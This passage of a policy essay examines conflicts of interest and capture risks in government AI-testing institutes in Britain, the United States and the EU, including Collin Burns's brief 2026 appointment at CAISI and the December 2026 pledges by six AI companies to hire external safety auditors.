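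The New York Times traces the institute to a Downing Street meeting, apparently this one, so the number of meetings is a poor guide to their importance. The committee did accept that some of Sunak's policies could have benefited companies like Anthropic.

The conditions on Sunak's work for Anthropic barred him from lobbying the British government for the company, contacting the government on its behalf, or advising on bids for government work. He could advise only on strategy, economics and geopolitics. These limits lasted two years from his last day in office. Because he had already been out for 14 months, they applied for about ten months, until July 2026. Only the ban on using privileged information was permanent. Sunak said he would give his pay to a charity that he and his wife had founded.

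Conditions like these can stop a former official from selling access, but they are much less effective against favours done while in office in the hope of a job. By the time an official applies to the committee, the relevant decisions are old, and the committee must rely largely on what the applicant, the company and the government tell it.

Elizabeth Kelly's move from the American institute to Anthropic raises the same problem. She directed the institute in 2024, when it agreed to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Federal law allows former senior officials to take such jobs, but it restricts their contacts with their old agency for a year and permanently bars them from representing a new employer on specific matters they handled. The institute made agreements with both companies, so the one with Anthropic is not a sign of favouritism, but two agreements are too few to rule it out.

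A long ban on company jobs would deter some of these moves, but it would also deter many recruits. An engineer on a two-year contract at the British institute may test models from most of the leading developers. Barring that engineer from working for any of them for another two years would be too harsh a condition for a short period of public service. A narrower rule seems better, requiring anyone who starts discussing a job with a company to disclose the talks and stop working on its models. American law already requires something similar of federal officials.

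### Why beliefs are harder to regulate

The European Union has an unusually clear independence rule for its AI experts. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) says the EU appointed 60 people in June 2026 to a scientific panel that advises on general-purpose models. Under the regulation, as reproduced in SpringLex's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), a member must be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with an AI provider during their term if the tie could affect their independence. Members must also declare their interests, and Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reported that these declarations would be public.

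The ban covers only current ties, so someone could leave a developer one day and join the panel the next. Japan's nuclear authority, by contrast, considers ties from the previous three years when it chooses commissioners. The wording also refers to the expert's own contracts, not an employer's. Charlotte Stix, a panel member, worked at Apollo Research in January 2026, and in November Apollo became one of OpenAI's outside assessors. If she still works there, the ban would not seem to apply, and the public would have to rely on her declaration.

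The rule also doesn't restrict members' views on AI. The members whose appointment the University of Cambridge announced include Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has spent much of his career studying threats to human survival. The rule would not address the concerns of a critic who thinks the safety community has too much influence.

A government that wanted to screen candidates for their beliefs would first have to choose which beliefs to exclude. A rule against hiring anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover above, say, 5% would have excluded Paul Christiano and many computer scientists who have no connection with effective altruism, while allowing someone who put the risk at zero and saw no reason to test for it. Candidates would also soon learn which answers would get them through the screening.

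The law is another obstacle. The US Supreme Court had already barred the government from dismissing ordinary public employees for their party allegiance, and in Rutan v. Republican Party of Illinois (1990) it extended that rule to hiring. The rule has an exception for jobs where party allegiance is a proper requirement. A court might not treat a view about AI like party membership, but if it did, the government would probably have more freedom in choosing a testing centre's director than in choosing its engineers.

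British employment law protects some philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones. In Grainger v Nicholson (2009), an appeal tribunal decided that a belief in man-made climate change and the moral duties that follow could qualify, but that an opinion based on the information available at the time could not. On that test, a forecast that AI will probably cause a catastrophe looks like an unprotected opinion. The conviction that one ought to do as much good as possible, including for future generations, has a better claim to protection. British ministers could therefore face the most legal risk if they ask about this conviction, which is the belief critics most dislike.

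It is fairer and more useful to check how evaluators' beliefs affect their work. An institute could ask evaluators to write down before a test what they expect and what result would change their minds. Brundage and colleagues recommend fixing the questions, measures and standard for success in advance, which scientists call pre-registration. A believer and a sceptic could both sign such a plan, and neither could then keep testing until they got the answer they preferred.

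### Competition, dissent and replication

Awarding grants competitively would have addressed much of the House Science Committee's complaint about NIST, but it doesn't help when only one group would want to apply. If an institute funds research on models that deceive their developers, the safety community will probably win most of the money even in a fair contest. People from outside that community need to help choose the topics as well as judge the bids.

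Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* lists diverse and independent experts among the ways to prevent capture. Someone who has investigated fraud and someone who has studied deceptive models will notice different gaps in a testing programme. But a mixed team helps little if the people who choose its topics all come from one group.

Moss and Carpenter's list also includes official "devil's advocates", an idea from Kwak's chapter on cultural capture. An AI institute would need two, one to argue that an alarming result came from a faulty set-up and one to argue that a reassuring result came from weak testing. Researchers at the British institute volunteered for the first job when they wrote *Lessons from a Chimp*, but volunteers move on to other work. An appointed dissenter would stay, though colleagues may dismiss objections that they know someone is paid to make. The role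 would be worthwhile only if the dissenter had access to the raw transcripts and the right to attach a written dissent to the published report. The inspector who raised the alarm before Three Mile Island had to bypass his managers to be heard.

When evaluators publish their methods, outsiders can find mistakes, whatever their cause. But developers can train on published questions, and some questions would help people who want to build weapons. In a paper summarised by the AI Security Institute, the Canadian AI safety institute recommends explaining a test's purpose and method while withholding the dangerous details. SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private and compares a model's scores on these and its other tasks, which can reveal whether the model has seen the others before. These are sensible compromises, but the evaluator still decides what is too dangerous to publish, and an evaluator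 who is more afraid of AI will probably publish less.

Outside replication is the best protection against biased beliefs, because sceptics can run the test themselves, but it is also the hardest to arrange. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* notes that organisations without a relationship with AI companies often can't get full access to models and training data. They would also need money for computing. A government could pay for a few replications each year by teams that the institute doesn't usually work with. Those teams should write at least some of their own software, or they will repeat the institute's errors.

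### The American centre in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to lead the American centre, then called CAISI, but he lost the job within days. He had worked at OpenAI and, since December 2024, at Anthropic. Earlier he had helped create MMLU, for years a standard test of what language models know.

According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that Burns had to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The Commerce Department instead told Mitchell that it had selected Chris Fall while Burns was still onboarding. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve but did not explain the change.

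The two accounts disagree about whether Burns had started, but this matters little because onboarding can include someone's first days at work. It matters more that only the Post's account includes a reason. Straight Arrow News reported the same reason and said he had lasted four days. Neither of the two accounts suggests that Burns had done anything wrong or was unfit for the work. If the White House discovered his last employer only after choosing him, it vetted him poorly, because the job was on his LinkedIn profile.

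The administration was then fighting Anthropic in court. Anthropic had told the Pentagon that its models could not be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". Yet Mitchell cites a report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview at the time.

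Fall had spent nearly four years as a vice-president of the nonprofit MITRE, after senior posts at the Energy Department and the Office of Naval Research. He knew far more than Burns about running government science, but had not come from a company that built frontier models. The centre's work continued. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the centre had renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, besides signing new ones with three more developers in May.

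The centre's position weakened on 2 June, when an executive order told the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. Budd pointed out in his letter to the White House that the NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. CAISI had no role in the order, and a Commerce spokesperson declined to answer questions about that, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

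A week later, reports emerged that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) attributes the instruction to officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and says it applied until the executive order took effect. This short entry on a tracking site apparently contains at least one mistake, since it says CAISI had published more than 40 evaluations, when NIST had said only that the centre had completed that many. Still, its explanation fits the order's preference for classified testing. The halt was incomplete, because evaluations of Chinese models continued to appear.

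Meanwhile, senior officials were competing for control of AI policy. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described a clash between Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) made Fall's resignation public on 20 July. The next day, Collins (2026) wrote in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* that nobody had given a reason. A Commerce official did say that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. That is hard to reconcile with the department's April statement, which called Fall the centre's next director, praised his scientific leadership and mentioned no time limit. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop*, but the centre still had no permanent director in November.

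On 4 August the White House went through its new framework for evaluating models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. The companies being tested could therefore discuss the rules with the government, but outside researchers could not read them. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to release the framework.

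In November the Associated Press reported that the administration had recently asked officials at the centre, by then called CAISSI, to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. If they are right, the informality is itself a problem because it leaves Congress no written order to examine.

### What the removal cost and what it protected

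People who saw a real conflict of interest in Burns's appointment had a reasonable case. The centre tests unreleased models, and Google or OpenAI might hesitate to hand one to someone who had just left a competitor. The government was also facing Anthropic in court. Axios' *"They screwed us"* (2026) recounts how the two sides fell out again in June and Anthropic's models went offline. One side or the other would probably have suspected a director fresh from the company of disloyalty.

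Ordinary conflict-of-interest rules would have dealt with part of this. Burns could have sold any Anthropic shares he held and recused himself from matters involving the company for a year, while a deputy handled Mythos. That would have been awkward, but the SEC managed with a chair who often had to recuse herself.

Brundage and colleagues propose a better compromise for private auditors. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many experts, recent employees of AI companies could do narrow technical work under a lead auditor with no such ties. The paper's many listed contributors include Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House, although it says they do not all endorse every claim. Applied to a government centre, the proposal would count against making Burns director so soon after he left Anthropic, but equally against losing him altogether, since he could have designed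 tests under somebody like Fall.

The administration did not apply a general rule against company ties. In March it had named Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, to the president's council of science advisers (Mitchell, 2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*). Trump later asked that council for a report on the risks of AI. The cases differ because an adviser does not see rivals' unreleased models, but Zuckerberg runs an AI company, while Burns had left one. The quarrel with Anthropic explains the different treatment better than concern about conflicts of interest does, which makes the removal look more like political control than protection against industry capture.

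The harm is harder to measure. The centre lost someone who had worked on frontier models at two leading developers, and it had three heads in about three months. The episode may also have deterred other candidates. An engineer who joins the government gives up a large salary and perhaps valuable shares, and will be less willing to do so if an affiliation on their CV can end the job in a week. This is plausible, but no published figures show whether applications fell.

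No public evidence links Burns's removal to the centre's later troubles. The executive order can explain the move to secrecy, and rivalry among senior officials can explain some of the confusion over who was in charge. The centre was small and had no legislation behind it, so it was vulnerable whoever led it. Burns might have defended it better than Fall did, or he might not have lasted any longer than Fall, particularly after June.

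Removing Burns also did little to prevent biased evaluations. If officials feared that he would exaggerate the danger of AI, they could have required him to publish his methods and invite outside checks, and those rules would have applied to his successors too. By August the government was keeping its framework secret, so it had less protection against any biased evaluator than it had in April. The dismissal of the vaccine committee likewise replaced people but did little about the alleged problem.

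### Six companies in need of auditors

On 3 December 2026 the White House said that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had each agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month (quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). Each company will also aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, noted that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

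None of the five dated commitments that Stan lists includes a standard for the auditors' independence, so a company could choose and pay its own auditor, including a firm run by its former staff.

The companies will be looking for the same people as the government institutes. Accounting and security firms can check procedures and computer systems, but somebody has to judge whether a model's tests were any good, and few people outside the developers and the safety community have done that. Some of the likely candidates helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, the best available proposal for regulating auditors, which lists contributors from AVERI, METR, Apollo and Transluce. These organisations have an interest in governments and companies buying more audits, but their proposals would also restrict their own business, which makes the paper more credible.

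Brundage and colleagues want public registers of auditors' conflicts of interest, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers in either direction. They would also ban payment that depends on an audit's result, but they don't think this is enough, because an auditor may still hope for more work from the same client. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* similarly argues that small assessors can easily come to depend on one AI company.

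Other professions limit that dependence by capping the share of an auditor's fees that can come from one client, typically at 10% or 15%. Frontier AI has too few clients for this to work neatly. An auditor that worked for all six companies and charged each the same would get 16.7% of its fees from each, which is above both caps. It would need at least seven equal clients to meet the 15% cap and ten to meet the 10% cap. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that audit firms could take on other kinds of work. They would prefer auditors' pay not to depend on the audited company at all, and they wanted progress on this by the end of 2026, when the six companies are due to have hired auditors.

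In the meantime, the AI Evaluator Forum has a voluntary standard, AEF-1. SecureBio's account of how it follows the standard shows what a company could agree to. SecureBio chooses its own methods and refuses any funding that depends on its findings. Developers can read a report before publication and ask for confidential business information to be removed, but they cannot cut unfavourable results. The White House could easily have included terms like these in the December commitments.

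Weak rules for private auditors would eventually affect governments too. Moss and Carpenter cite the economist Luigi Zingales's argument that an interest group can capture an agency indirectly by capturing the profession it relies on for information and recruits. If most people who know how to test frontier models come to earn their living from AI companies' audit fees, the public institutes will have to recruit from among them, however strict their own rules are.
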